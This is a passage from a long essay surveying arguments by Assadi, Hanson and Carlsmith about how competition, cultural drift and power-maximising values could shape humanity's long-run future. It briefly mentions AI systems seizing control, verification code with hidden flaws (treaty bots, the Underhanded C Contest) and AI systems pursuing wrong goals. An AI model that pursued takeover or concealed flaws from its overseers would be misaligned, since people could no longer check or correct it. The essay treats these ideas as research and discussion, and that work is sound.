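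Assadi's main historical example is the spread of farming. Farming produces more food from the same land than hunting and gathering, so farmers became more numerous and tended to win when the two groups fought over land. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers died, moved away or became farmers. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, and Jared Diamond called the change the worst mistake in human history. Assadi replies that it wasn't really a mistake, because nobody chose it. In the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, he acknowledged that there are almost no written accounts from the period of what people would have preferred.

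Farming can also serve as an argument against central authority. A council of hunter-gatherers that banned farming everywhere would have spared many generations hunger and disease. It would probably also have prevented writing, science and modern medicine, none of which its members could have imagined. Assadi's definition allows for this, because he leaves open how good or bad an unchosen future would be.

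The political scientist Allan Dafoe coined the term "value erosion" for the risk that competition will permanently and drastically reduce what humanity could achieve. Value erosion could happen even in a world full of good things, if a far better world had been possible.

Assadi describes two ways competition could have lasting effects. If technology stopped advancing, the most competitive practices at that point might dominate indefinitely. Competition might also change what people value, so that even if they later gained control of the future, they would choose differently from their ancestors. A singleton that formed too late might therefore lock in the values that competition had produced.

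He argues that any one of three conditions could prevent an evolutionary future:

- A world government could ban practices that give their users an advantage but have results that people don't want.
- Independent powers could agree to avoid such practices and enforce the agreement among themselves, which he calls strong multilateral coordination.
- A strong defensive advantage could let each society ignore its competitors, because holding resources would cost far less than seizing them.

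None of these conditions guarantees success, but Assadi doesn't see how people could avoid an evolutionary future without at least one of them. That gives a lower bound:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

Assadi doesn't endorse any numbers. With invented values, the bound is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.21. We can use the same values to divide the future into four cases.

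| Case | Probability |
|---|---|
| A world government exists | 0.30 |
| No world government, but strong coordination | 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 |
| Neither of these, but a strong defensive advantage | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.21 |
| None of the three | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.21 |

The true probability could be higher, because competition might still determine the future in the first three cases. For example, a world government might tolerate competition. If competition determined the future a quarter of the time in those three cases, the total would be 0.21 + 0.25 × 0.79, or about 41%. The formula also assumes that humanity survives and that AI systems don't seize control. If there were a 20% chance that one of these assumptions failed first, the bound would fall from 21% to about 17%.

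Assadi concludes that we can dismiss an evolutionary future only if we are very confident that at least one of the conditions will hold. This takes less confidence in each condition than we might expect. Someone who gave each of the three an 80% chance of holding, even if the earlier ones had failed, would put the chance of an evolutionary future at 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, at most.

But it would be hard to justify the same 80% at every step. A world too suspicious to form a government would probably struggle with treaties as well. By contrast, difficulty of conquest may make a single government less likely but secure independent states more likely. Assadi's example is North Korea. Its economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but it has nuclear weapons and artillery that could devastate Seoul, so attacking it would lead to very heavy losses.

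The formula also doesn't include how long each condition must last. A world government that lasted a million years would cover only about a thousandth of the time the Earth is likely to remain habitable. Its effects could last much longer if it left behind treaties or defences that kept working.

### Agreements between independent powers

Assadi takes his examples of coordination without a government from Elinor Ostrom, who won a Nobel prize for her research on how communities manage shared resources. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, limited the number of licences and divided their waters into numbered spots. They drew lots for starting spots, and each boat moved one spot every day. Anyone who cheated would be fishing in someone else's spot, so the fishers could enforce the rules themselves. On a larger scale, countries agreed to restrict CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer,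 without a world government to compel them.

Rival states find it harder to settle disputes over power. Assadi, following the political scientist James Fearon, discusses two reasons why even rational states may fail to reach an agreement that would benefit both sides.

For example, suppose two states dispute land worth 100. Both know that the stronger one would have a 60% chance of winning a war, and that fighting would cost each side 10. On average, war would leave the stronger state with 50 and the weaker with 30. Any peaceful division that gave the stronger state between 50 and 70 would therefore be better for both.

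However, the two states may not have the same information. Suppose the stronger state has a secret weapon that raises its chance of winning to 85%. It now wants at least 75, but the weaker state still believes the chance is 60% and won't give up more than 70. The stronger state could reveal the weapon, but that might help its rival counter it. Assadi suggests that new cryptographic methods might let a state prove one relevant fact about its forces while keeping the rest secret.

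The two states may also be unable to commit to a deal. Suppose both know everything and agree that the stronger state will get 60, but the extra land would raise its chance of winning a later war to 75%. It could then demand up to 85, leaving the weaker state 15. If the weaker state foresees this, it will prefer to fight immediately, which would get it 30 on average.

Jon Hovi and colleagues proposed a partial remedy for environmental treaties, in which each country pays a large deposit and loses it if it breaks the rules. In the example, the stronger state would gain 25 by making the new demand, so a deposit of more than 25 would remove the temptation.

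But someone has to hold the deposit. In the Hear This Idea interview, Assadi mentions a commission that settled most of the claims between Americans and Iranians after the Iranian revolution. It paid them from frozen Iranian assets, which US banks already held. A permanent agreement among all the world's powers would need a holder that could keep the money from any of them, and such a holder might itself be close to a singleton.

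Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman have suggested that rivals could jointly build "treaty bots", robots that would enforce an agreement by themselves. Each side would have to be sure that the other had not hidden a flaw in them. Assadi uses the 2015 Underhanded C Contest to show how difficult this could be. Programmers had to write code that looked sound to experts but secretly gave false results in a nuclear disarmament inspection. The winning program could make an object with very little fissile material pass as a warhead, so a country could have dismantled fakes while keeping its real weapons.

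Some writers expect AGIs to solve such problems by reading each other's code and changing their own to make binding promises. Assadi thinks it is too early to be confident of this, because future AI systems may be as hard to read as human brains. MacAskill is more optimistic, and argues in the Forethought essay that if people learn to understand what goes on inside AI systems, two countries could each check that the other's military AIs were loyal to their treaty. Such a treaty could last indefinitely, so it could lock in a bad arrangement as easily as a good one.

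Treaties would preserve more diversity of institutions than a world government would. States could keep their own laws, and people could move between them and compare the results. But a treaty that stopped states from outgrowing one another would also protect badly governed states, which would no longer lose wealth and influence to better-governed ones.

Coordination is also easiest among people who want the same things. Assadi considers several ways people's values might converge. They might find that most of their disagreements are about facts, discover moral truths, or reach similar conclusions after careful reflection. Any of these would make agreement easier but reduce the diversity of values. This loss might not matter if everyone converged on the right answer, but if they were all wrong, hardly anyone would be left to point out the mistake.

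### Distance as a defence

Assadi uses the people of the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean as a historical example of a strong defensive advantage. Farmers took over most good land on the continents, but for a long time they couldn't reach the most remote islands, and hunter-gatherers there kept their way of life. Better ships eventually removed this protection. Castles and trenches also favoured defenders until attackers found ways to overcome them.

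The distances between stars might protect people for much longer. How much longer depends on what defence costs and how quickly rivals grow. In the earlier example of a walled society, defence cost 5% of its faster-growing rivals' income and took up the society's whole income after about 307 years. If distance cut the cost to 0.01% of the rivals' income, this would take about 944 years.

Even an enormous defensive advantage only delays a society's defeat if its rivals can keep growing faster than it does. If all resources had owners and growth stopped, defence would no longer need to keep expanding and the advantage could last. Societies might therefore have to survive a race for resources before they could safely do what they liked, as Shulman and Christiano had suggested.

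This race could begin soon after AGI arrives. MacAskill says that minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output would probably be enough to send small, very fast spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. If the first group to reach a star system could keep it, the groups most powerful at that moment might own nearly everything from then on. An auction would favour the richest. The diversity that survived would depend on who took part, and defence would then preserve the distribution whether or not it was fair.

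In a 2025 forum discussion, one participant estimated a roughly 80% chance that defenders will have the advantage in space. They argued that attackers must send everything across vast distances, while whoever arrives first can protect a star system with a small fraction of its resources. They also saw a serious counterargument, that the most efficient structures in space might be too large to dodge an attack, so a society might have to choose between efficiency and safety.

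Others in the discussion worried about weapons that destroy resources without capturing them. One hypothetical example is vacuum decay, in which a small region of space would collapse into a more stable state and the collapse would spread at nearly the speed of light, destroying everything it reached. The same participant didn't count this against defence, because nobody would gain resources from it, but put the chance that someone could cause it at about 40%. If someone could, a small group anywhere might be able to destroy every society within reach, and preventing the attack would require effective policing everywhere. Both figures are guesses, but together they suggest that a world safe from conquest might still need some central control.

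The physics may become more favourable in the very long run. Assadi notes that in tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will carry groups of galaxies so far apart that nothing can travel between them. Until then, people would have to find another way to stay safe.

A strong defensive advantage would probably preserve more diversity between societies than the other two conditions, since no society would need a ruler's permission or its neighbours' agreement to be different. But it would also weaken the outside corrections that Bostrom listed. Neighbours could not invade a bad society, people who wanted to leave might face a journey of many years, and people would hear about better ways to live only if their rulers allowed it.

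Secure borders also wouldn't stop selection within each society. To protect love and art from it, each society would need its own central authority or some other way to restrain competition, and a central authority could use the methods MacAskill describes to make itself permanent. The result might be thousands of small singletons. If each had a 30% chance of going bad, as in the earlier example of ten societies, about 300 out of every 1,000 would go bad, and the other 700 could do very little to help the people in them.

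## From 2024: Hanson's argument that a merging world culture is losing its ability to adapt

Treaties and strong defences could keep many societies independent, but independent societies can still become alike. Since 2024, Hanson has argued that the world's cultures have largely merged into one without any ruler forcing them to, and that the merged culture is losing its ability to adapt. He calls the problem cultural drift, meaning change in shared norms that selection no longer constrains. He set out the argument in *Beware Cultural Drift*, an essay for the magazine Quillette in April 2024, and *My Culture Posts*, a list on his blog, includes more than forty other posts on culture from that year. In 2009 he had described the present as a short break from selection, and he now thinks that break may bring down our civilisation.

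### How shared norms improve and how they drift

In *Our Big Oops* (2025), Hanson starts from the view that humans owe their success to copying each other. Useful habits spread, and harmful ones disappear along with the groups that hold them. One person or firm can easily change some habits, such as how a shop takes payment, but other habits are norms that hardly anyone can change alone. A couple who want three children by 25 can't make employers stop asking for degrees, or make their friends have babies at the same time. Hanson uses "culture" to mean only these shared norms.

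Hanson thinks technology and business practices are improving faster than ever, because firms can vary them one at a time. Shared norms improve only if whole cultures differ and the better ones replace the worse. He compares these norms to the features that define a biological species, which hardly vary among its members. Evolution explores such features faster with many small species than with a few large ones. He built a 2024 conference talk on this comparison, according to *Trying to understand Hanson’s Cultural Drift argument*.

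Hanson thinks conditions for improving norms were good three hundred years ago and have since become worse in four ways:

- There is less variety. Hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures merged into a few hundred national ones, and these are merging into one culture shared by the world's elites.
- Selection is weaker. War, famine and disease used to destroy failing cultures, and their neighbours took over the land. Now cultures hardly ever die. The main pressure left is differences in birth rates, which take centuries to have much effect.
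- Surroundings change faster. World population once took about a thousand years to double, while the world economy now doubles in less than twenty.
- Norms change faster too. People admire activists who overturn old norms, mostly for reasons unrelated to whether the new ones help a society last.

Hanson gives no equations, but an invented model shows how variety and selection work together. In the model, a norm can take any value on a scale, and zero is the value that best helps a society last. Every society's value moves at random by about one unit each generation. Without selection, a society will typically be √*n* units from zero after *n* generations. Selection means that the societies furthest from zero collapse in each generation and copies of the others replace them.

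| | Typical distance from zero after 100 generations |
|---|---|
| 1,000 societies, worst half replaced each generation | about 1 |
| 1,000 societies, worst 1% replaced each generation | about 5 |
| 1,000 societies, none replaced | 10 |
| One world culture | 10 |

Without replacement, a thousand societies do no better on average than one. But a few of them will still be close to zero by luck, so selection could start again from those, whereas a single culture leaves no others to select from. If each step is three units instead of one, the world culture drifts faster and is 10 units off after only 11 generations.

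The model leaves out imitation. Several countries abolished slavery without collapsing first, partly because the idea spread from places that had already abolished it. Waring and Wood argue in the University of Maine's *Culture is driving a major shift in human evolution, new theory proposes* that farming methods and legal codes spread and adapt far faster than genes do. Hanson agrees that people still copy those they admire, but he thinks the marks of status that determine whom they admire are drifting too, so fast copying could spread a harmful norm as easily as a useful one.

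He also expects some drift to have a direction. In his account, selection once pushed foragers into the ways of farmers, and people drift back toward forager ways when that pressure weakens. They then have more travel, leisure, democracy and casual sex, less war, religion, self-control and work, and fewer children.

### Whether cultures are merging

The long-run loss of variety seems clear for languages and village customs, but it is less clear that national cultures are now merging. In *Worldwide Divergence of Values*, Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev (2024) compared World Values Survey answers from 76 countries between 1981 and 2022 and found that values had moved apart overall. The gap grew most on tolerance and self-expression, especially between rich Western countries and the rest. Within regions, however, countries became more alike.

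This is a limited problem for Hanson. Forty years of divergence between national averages can't undo the earlier loss of hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures. He is also talking about elites, and a survey of whole populations could miss officials and professors in distant capitals growing more alike. But if his claim is only about elites, he needs to show that their norms govern how everyone else lives.

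Old cultural differences can also last a long time. Galor, Klemp and Wainstock (2026), in *Cultural Evolution*, argue that when people migrated or their economies changed, their inherited habits no longer suited their surroundings. Those habits then changed as parents passed on ones that suited the new conditions, people borrowed from other societies, and selection favoured groups whose habits fitted better. The three researchers tested the theory on folklore, music, visual representations of common concepts, and how much people's answers about norms and values varied. They found that societies whose ancestors came from very different environments differ more in culture, and that societies descended from more diverse prehistoric populations are more diverse today, even though shared surroundings and social norms push their members to become alike.

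Their earlier paper, *Roots of Cultural Diversity*, found that diversity within a society falls with the distance its ancestors migrated from Africa. If a migration tens of thousands of years ago still shows up in people's values, a century of films and universities may not erase the differences quickly. However, these comparisons are between societies and don't track the same society over time, so they can't show whether total variety is shrinking. Folk tales could also stay varied while norms about marriage and schooling converge.

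Some readers of *Our Big Oops* thought that the merging had already peaked. They pointed to the rise of China, America's retreat from world affairs and online communities that feel more different from each other than Britain does from Australia. This variety may be enough for invention. *Paradox of diversity*, a study of innovation, models a trade-off in which diversity supplies ideas to combine but makes it harder for people to communicate and coordinate. But for the norms Hanson discusses, the difficulty is coordination. Members of an online group that favours early marriage still live under the same laws as everyone else, apply to the same employers and send their children to the same schools.

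### What falling birth rates show

Hanson suspects harmful drift in mental illness, drug addiction, overcomplicated law and overspending on education and medicine, but he considers fertility the most plausible case. Fertility is also the easiest to test, because a society with too few births will shrink even if it does everything else well.

Birth rates have fallen faster than the UN's 2024 projections implied. The economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde wrote in *The Luxury of Children* (2026) that world fertility dropped below the replacement rate in 2025, and that population would peak around 2055, about thirty years earlier than the UN expected. IFLScience's *Has The World Already Dropped Below Replacement Fertility Rate?* (2026) reports that humanity is probably below replacement for the first time. According to Kearney and Levine's *Why Is Fertility So Low in High Income Countries?* (2025),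 women in Japan, Canada, Greece and Italy now average fewer than 1.5 children, and those in South Korea, Singapore and China average one or fewer.

If replacement takes 2.1 births per woman, the effect builds up like this:

| Births per woman | Size of each generation compared with its parents' | After four generations |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 71% | 26% |
| 1.0 | 48% | 5% |

Economists disagree about the cause. Kearney and Levine, who come closest to Hanson, think changes in norms about work, parenting, gender roles and leisure have made parenthood less central to adult life, and that this explains more than the cost of children or policy at any particular time. But they also mention the wider range of things people can now do and buy, and someone who would rather travel than have a third child isn't necessarily following a bad norm.

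In *Humanity Is No Longer Replacing Itself, and No Market Will Fix It*, Fernández-Villaverde (2026) puts more weight on costs. He and Patrick Norrick estimate that modern life has made childlessness cheap and a third child more expensive. Most of the recent decline in fertility has come in low- and middle-income countries, and richer people and countries increasingly have more children than poorer ones. This is awkward for Hanson, because if the norms of a world elite were the main cause, we would expect the elite to have the fewest children. He could answer that poorer people copy the elite's expensive way of raising children without having the money for it, and the figures so far don't rule that out.

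The strongest evidence for norms is that some groups still have large families within modern economies. Hanson says the Amish in America and the Haredim, who are strictly observant Jews, have been doubling about every twenty years. The Haredim live in modern cities, so modern prices can't be the whole explanation. Critics reply that both groups depend on the surrounding society for protection. That makes it doubtful that everyone could live as they do, but it doesn't change the point about prices.

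Norms might also be harmful because they change too slowly. Nunn (2022) argues in *On the Dynamics of Human Behavior* that following tradition is often sensible, but that traditions fit badly once the world has changed. A norm of finishing education before marriage might have worked well when courses were short, but might delay families too much now that they are long. Hanson includes fast-changing surroundings in his own account, so the two explanations overlap. But if norms lag behind, people should change them sooner, whereas random drift calls for changing them less or testing the changes better.

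### From fewer births to a falling civilisation

Hanson thinks world population and the economy may soon peak and decline, and that innovation would then stop. In his projection, groups like the Amish and Haredim would fill the world over the next few centuries, much as Christians took over the Roman Empire. They would then grow rich and peaceful, merge into a new world culture and start to drift in turn.

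The takeover scenario assumes steady exponential growth. A group of 2 million that doubles every twenty years reaches 2 billion in two centuries and 8 billion after 240 years. If enough of its children leave to stretch the doubling time to forty years, reaching 8 billion takes 480 years. When readers called this a naive extrapolation, Hanson agreed and said he didn't consider it very likely, only likelier than any other specific scenario they could describe. This is a modest claim, because the most likely of a thousand detailed futures can still be very improbable.

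The step from fewer people to no innovation is weaker. In a simple version of the economic models behind it, each person adds the same number of new ideas every year. If population falls by 1% a year forever, all future people together add only as many ideas as a population that stayed at today's size would add in a hundred years. *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, an essay by someone who had interviewed Hanson, points out that the economist Charles Jones, whose model Hanson cites, said his results were not a forecast.

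The interviewer also quotes Robert Boyd, a leading researcher on cultural evolution. Boyd thinks science now depends much less on population, because universities and other institutions have made innovation routine. He cites a model in which complicated skills take longer to learn, so each extra person adds less. He says ten billion people is already a lot, and he would worry more at 100,000. Hanson replied that Boyd probably didn't know the relevant economics.

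Hanson accepts that machines could keep innovation going if human-level AI became cheap before the decline went too far. He doubted this would happen in the 50 to 100 years he thought were left. That doubt looks much too pessimistic given how fast AI has advanced. Machines that do research would remove the limit in the simple model, because their number need not fall with the human population, but they wouldn't by themselves stop human norms from drifting.

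### Adaptive norms and good ones

In Hanson's argument, a norm is adaptive if it helps the people who hold it continue as a lineage, whether or not it is kind, fair or true. His list of changes since farming shows how much being adaptive can differ from being good. If weaker selection has brought more democracy and less war, many people would call that part of the drift progress, even if it came with fewer births. Early farming, by contrast, helped farmers multiply while making them hungrier and sicker.

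Hanson replies that lineages with maladaptive behaviour disappear, so anyone who wants to achieve something through distant descendants needs those descendants to exist. This seems right, but it shows only that survival is necessary, not that people should prefer whichever norm makes them multiply fastest. A society with 2.1 births per woman can last indefinitely even if its people spend their evenings on music. Its share of the world's population may shrink if others grow faster, but Hanson's reply is about lineages that disappear.

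His reply also matters less to people who don't mind who carries on their values. At first, the interviewer thought a future full of Amish descendants "doesn't sound so bad" compared with human extinction. Hanson fears that such a world would give up truth-seeking, which he holds sacred. The interviewer suggested that something like monasteries might preserve it through a dark age, as they have preserved learning before. The interviewer also noticed that the argument seems circular, because we want to save parts of our culture from natural selection, yet resisting natural selection is supposedly destroying that culture.

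The circularity goes away if people value some norms for their own sake and others mostly for their effects. Hanson can want to keep open inquiry whether or not it helps anyone multiply, and still want norms about work and family to be judged by whether they are adaptive. But he then needs a reason for exempting inquiry that others couldn't also use to exempt democracy or having one child. Adaptiveness can't be that reason, because the same standard would apply to all three.

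### What drift means for a protective authority

Hanson's argument suggests that the traits Bostrom wanted to protect can also decay when nothing selects for them, as the stored facts did in Hintze's language models. Suppose a central authority guaranteed every society its land, income and population regardless of its customs. A society whose parents gradually became neglectful would receive as much as one whose parents stayed loving, so the arrangement would put no pressure on the neglectful society to change.

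Bostrom's proposal is less exposed to this than a simple guarantee, because changing the fitness function redirects selection without stopping it. Whatever the authority rewards would stay under selection pressure. Norms it didn't measure could drift, and so could the norms of the officials who choose the rewards. If those officials and their advisers all belong to the same world elite, they may all make the same mistake, and it may seem natural to them.

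An authority could prevent drift by using the methods MacAskill describes to make its values permanent, but protecting against drift tends to increase the risk of lock-in, and vice versa.

The argument also weakens the case for relying on many separate states, because governments whose officials attended the same universities and admire the same people could fail together even if no treaty or conquest had united them. Hanson had defended competition between states as a remedy for decay, but on his newer view it does little to correct norms that all the states share. Mill feared something similar when he wrote that public opinion was making people alike, although he cared more about individual character than about which societies would last.

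### Remedies and their costs

Hanson doesn't think any remedy is attractive.

| Remedy | How it could help | Cost or obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Split the world into many small, insular groups | More variety | Hard to enforce, and innovation would suffer |
| Bring back poverty, war and disease | Stronger selection | Enormous suffering |
| Raise birth rates greatly | More competition | Poverty could return |
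| Let human-level AI or uploads compete | Wages at subsistence, so harsher selection | Helps only if they can develop cultures separate from ours |

Hanson warns that even these remedies might not be enough, because we may already be far from the conditions in which norms adapt well. The AI remedy is especially strange from Bostrom's point of view, since uploads competing at subsistence are the danger he wanted a singleton to protect us from.

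The interviewer found several obstacles to even the mild-sounding option of creating new insular groups. A group's children join the mainstream unless it is very closed, and outsiders call closed groups cults and want to stop them. National laws already decide much of what a community might want to do differently. A government could instead try to steer its own culture, but past attempts mostly failed, sometimes terribly, and Social Darwinism gave the idea a bad name.

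Hanson also wants markets to replace custom in more areas of life. People object that profit has no place in marriage or child-rearing, and that investors don't look far ahead. He blames the short-sightedness partly on the law. In his account, a British court ruling in the late 19th century stopped people from creating foundations that reinvest all their money. Without such limits, foundations would grow faster than the economy until their wealth pushed interest rates down to the economy's growth rate. At 5% interest, $100 due in a century is worth 76 cents today. At 1%, it is worth $37, so investors would have much more reason to care about the distant future.

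That would make capital patient, but it wouldn't determine what patient capital should pay for. A foundation might support large families or monuments to its founder. Its aims could also drift, as Christiano warned about charities that outlive their founders.

Many of Hanson's critics would rather rely on deliberate reasoning, since societies can notice a harmful norm and change it without waiting for anyone to die out, and governments have begun to pay attention to fertility. Hanson allows that something other than natural selection might eventually guide culture, but he says this would require even more radical changes. He returns to the problem in his newest posts, including *Innovation Without Feedback Is Drift* (September 2026) and *Directed Culture Trials* (October 2026). In the second, he warns that civilisations may keep rising and falling unless people find ways to drive adaptation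 "besides mass death and fragmentation".

Deliberate feedback could come, for example, from a trial in which fifty regions volunteer and half of them, chosen by lot, shorten schooling by two years. After ten years, researchers would compare births, incomes and life satisfaction. This would be far quicker than waiting centuries for one culture to outgrow another, and it would work without anyone having to starve. But employers elsewhere would still ask for the old qualifications, so the regions couldn't fully try the new norm. Ten years is also too short to learn whether the grandchildren would keep it.

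A central authority could make such trials much better by requiring employers everywhere to accept the new qualifications and guaranteeing people the right to leave a region whose experiment they disliked. It would also decide which results count as success. If it counted only births, it would select for the same thing natural selection does. It might spread a way of life that everyone enjoys but that dies out within a few generations if satisfaction were its only measure.

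## 2025 and 2026: how much competition to restrain

Bostrom feared that competition would remove what people value, while Hanson now fears that shared norms will decay because they face too little competition. In *Can Goodness Compete?*, a talk from July 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith tried to work out which kinds of competition people would have to stop. He asked whether agents who care about such things as consciousness, joy, beauty, leisure and the protection of the weak can compete in the very long run with agents who don't.

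### Competitive workers and competitive values

Carlsmith thinks biological humans will eventually be uncompetitive at almost every job. Some people hope customers will always prefer human poets and priests, but he points out that this assumes the customers are humans who still have money.

Human values might stay competitive even if human labour doesn't. Suppose a mother hires a guard to protect her children. The guard's work serves the mother's values, so neither she nor the children need to be good at fighting. AI systems could similarly earn money and defend territory for people, who would spend the proceeds on music and friendship. Carlsmith finds this picture strange, but uses it to ask whether good values would still be at a disadvantage if machines did exactly what their owners wanted.

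Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give one reason to think so in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served human interests only because they needed people to take part, and that once machines can replace people, decision-makers who refuse to replace them will lose out to those who do. Carlsmith thinks this worry is clearest when understood as the claim that some values put their holders at a greater competitive disadvantage than others, apart from the difficulty of getting machines to follow them.

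### Contests that an agreement can end

Carlsmith separates two problems that he thinks Alexander's essay on Moloch treated as one. In one, competition leaves everybody worse off than they could have been. For example, suppose two groups have 100 galaxies within reach. A group that races gets there first, but burns 40% of the galaxies it captures for fuel.

| | Galaxies left for A | Galaxies left for B |
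|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 50 | 50 |
| Only A races | 54 | 10 |
| Only B races | 10 | 54 |
| Both race | 30 | 30 |

Like Alexander's fish farmers, the two groups end up worse off, with 30 galaxies each instead of 50, so both would welcome a treaty they could enforce. Arms races work the same way. Carlsmith admits that coordination is difficult, but he is optimistic about avoiding many such contests because better technology may help rivals make promises they can't break.

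Now suppose that B has power-maximising values, which prize growth and the consumption of resources for their own sake. Carlsmith called such values "locust-like", though during the discussion he regretted making their holders sound like pests. A power-maximiser wants to burn galaxies, so a treaty not to race offers it nothing, and it would also enjoy an arms race. Carlsmith compares offering to cooperate with such an agent to making the same offer to a leopard.

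He may be too pessimistic about agreements here. If both sides race, B gets 50 galaxies to burn and A is left with 30. Both would gain if A let B burn 51 galaxies in return for leaving the other 49 alone. The deal would still sacrifice about half of the galaxies, and B would have good reason to take the rest once it was strong enough. An agreement can therefore limit the damage, but only if A can defend its share or someone else can enforce the deal.

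### The strategy-stealing assumption

The second problem is whether good values are inherently at a disadvantage. Under the strategy-stealing assumption, they aren't, because those who hold them can copy whatever their competitors do.

The name comes from a proof about games such as noughts and crosses, in which an extra move never hurts the player who makes it. Suppose the second player had a strategy that always won. The first player could make any opening move, then pretend to be the second player and follow that strategy. Both players would win, which is impossible, so the second player can't have such a strategy.

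Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, applied the idea to competition with AI systems that don't share human values. Carlsmith illustrates it with a utilitarian, who wants to maximize happiness, and an agent that wants to maximize paperclips. Both fight, trade and build in the same way, and differ only in what they finally make with their resources. This is a more general form of the compete-now-spend-later argument.

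In noughts and crosses, both players share a board and may make the same moves, but real competitors may be unable or unwilling to do everything their rivals do. In the discussion of Christiano's essay, Dai argued that an AI system that respects its owner's wishes will also respect the owner's mistakes, and that people can't copy a strategy that is too subtle for them to understand. Christiano replied that the owner wouldn't need to choose the strategy. The owner could just tell the system to gain influence that the owner can later use for any purpose, while keeping the owner in control. But he accepted that some people might hand their resources to an AI system with the wrong goals because they thought it was a good idea at the time.

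The assumption also suits some values better than others. A utilitarian can postpone happiness for a million years if that produces more of it, but someone who values living honestly among friends every day would give up part of what matters to her by waiting.

### Where copying may fail

Carlsmith worries most about power-maximising values. He imagines agents who arrive in a new galaxy and burn it as fast as possible, just to reach the next one 1% faster. A paperclip-maker wouldn't copy them, because it wants to turn the galaxy into paperclips.

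As Shulman had pointed out, such a small advantage matters much less if there is a limit to how far anyone can travel. Suppose two groups start a distance *D* apart and expand in all directions, one 1% faster than the other, and whoever reaches a place first keeps it. The slower group wins only the places inside a sphere with a radius of

*D* × 1.01 / (1.01² − 1) ≈ 50*D*

In an endless universe, the slower group would get almost nothing. But if neither group could travel further than about 10*D* from the midpoint between them, the slower group would still get about 46%. Most of the loss would then come from the galaxies that the power-maximisers burned in their own territory.

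Carlsmith lists several other ways in which copying might fail:

- **Moral constraints.** A competitor may lie, cheat and steal when a good agent won't. The most competitive strategy might also involve suffering or tyranny, which a good agent wants to avoid for its own sake. Carlsmith doesn't find the recent success of liberal democracies very reassuring, because about a hundred years of data cover few of the possible political systems.
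- **Vulnerable dependants.** Good agents may have to protect frail biological humans, while their rivals have nobody to protect.
- **Indifference to value drift.** An agent that doesn't care what its successors value can save the cost of checking them.
- **Haste.** An agent that never stops to ask whether its strategy is cruel may get ahead, even if it would be horrified once it thought about it.
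- **Persuasion.** Some values may simply be easier to spread than others.

These disadvantages differ greatly in size. Honesty has disadvantages, but an agent can often get better terms than a liar if others can verify its honesty. Feeding humans would take a negligible share of the resources of a civilisation that had settled many stars, since all life on Earth lives on less than a billionth of the Sun's output. The humans' vulnerability matters more, because an enemy could threaten them however rich their protectors were.

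Haste seems the most serious problem for people who are unsure what they value. One participant in an online discussion of the talk pointed out that a race to launch space probes would disadvantage those who want to reflect first. Nobody could call the probes back, so those who waited even briefly might lose most of their influence.

Indifference to value drift gives an agent an advantage but doesn't help its own values prevail, because its resources pass to successors who may want something else. If some of those successors value growth for its own sake, selection can favour them, as Hanson argued in 2021. Carlsmith describes a similar pressure on any agent that starts to enjoy gaining power instead of treating it as a means.

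A questioner objected that the assumption might fail in either direction, since bad agents can have scruples and weaknesses too. Carlsmith conceded that he was allowed to pick the competitor against which good values do worst. It would be very surprising if no possible set of values had any advantage over yours, but the worst possible competitor may never appear, which he saw as a reason for hope. How much hope depends on how many sets of values are tried. A few states competing for a century will try very few, while trillions of rapidly copied minds might try a great many.

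### What restraint would require

Carlsmith says that people would have to stop the more competitive values from arising or gaining much power to deal with the failures that agreements can't fix. They might ban the creation of power-maximising agents, or limit reproduction, space settlement, new technology and the build-up of weapons. The idea frightens him, and he compares it to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that one of them would overthrow him.

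Carlsmith is also unsure whether such limits could work. Whoever imposed them would have to foresee new threats, manage their own internal conflicts and watch for selection at every level, from individual minds to whole institutions. They would also have to let society keep learning and changing, as a good society should. He isn't sure that technology will eventually reach its limits and let people shape the world as they please, as many futurists assume, or that we should want it to.

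Even if restraint were possible, its supporters might not get the version they wanted. Carlsmith fears totalitarianism, but also incompetence, stagnation and a world in which everyone is alike. He mentions the vices of guilds and monopolies, which do their work badly and keep out anyone who might do it better. A body that licensed new ways of life would also be tempted to keep out newcomers, because every licence could create a rival.

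One questioner suggested allowing all values except power-maximising ones. Carlsmith thought this might work if the other failures were minor. It would protect far more diversity than a list of approved ways of life, because people could live in ways nobody had imagined without asking permission. But somebody would have to decide where ambition ends and power-maximising begins. Another questioner observed that the first power-maximisers would probably be only partly committed to maximising power. A firm that expands partly to serve its customers and partly because its managers like expansion could be classified either way.

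An invented example shows how the amount of restraint matters. Each figure is the expected loss, as a percentage of the best possible future.

| Restraint | Loss from competition | Loss from misrule and stagnation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Ban on creating power-maximising agents | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| The ban, plus limits on settling space | 12 | 10 | 22 |
| All of these, plus licences for new technology | 9 | 16 | 25 |
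| All of these, plus control over what people may value | 8 | 40 | 48 |

With these figures, the best policy is the ban plus limits on settling space. Someone who thought misrule and stagnation would cause twice as much loss should choose only the ban, with a total loss of 30. In either case, control over people's values should be rejected, because it prevents very little further loss from competition and greatly increases the danger of misrule. Bostrom and Alexander mostly compared a world with a central authority to one without, but an authority with one narrow power is very different from one that controls everything.

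Carlsmith also points out that people might need similar controls for other reasons, such as stopping sadists from creating minds to torture, or stopping small groups from obtaining weapons that could destroy everything. If a world needed those controls anyway, a ban on power-maximising agents would add less to the danger of tyranny than the table implies.

### Whether unrestrained competition would make everything alike

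Carlsmith tried to imagine a world that power-maximisers had won. He thinks it would still contain minds, because its inhabitants would have to build spaceships, solve new problems and outwit each other. If any mind that can model itself is conscious, such a world would contain plenty of consciousness. Cooperation might survive too, because it is useful, but he doubts that kindness to the weak would. He has similar doubts about beauty, since missiles aren't that beautiful. He left open whether one highly efficient way of life would spread everywhere or whether many different strategies would coexist, as in an ecosystem.

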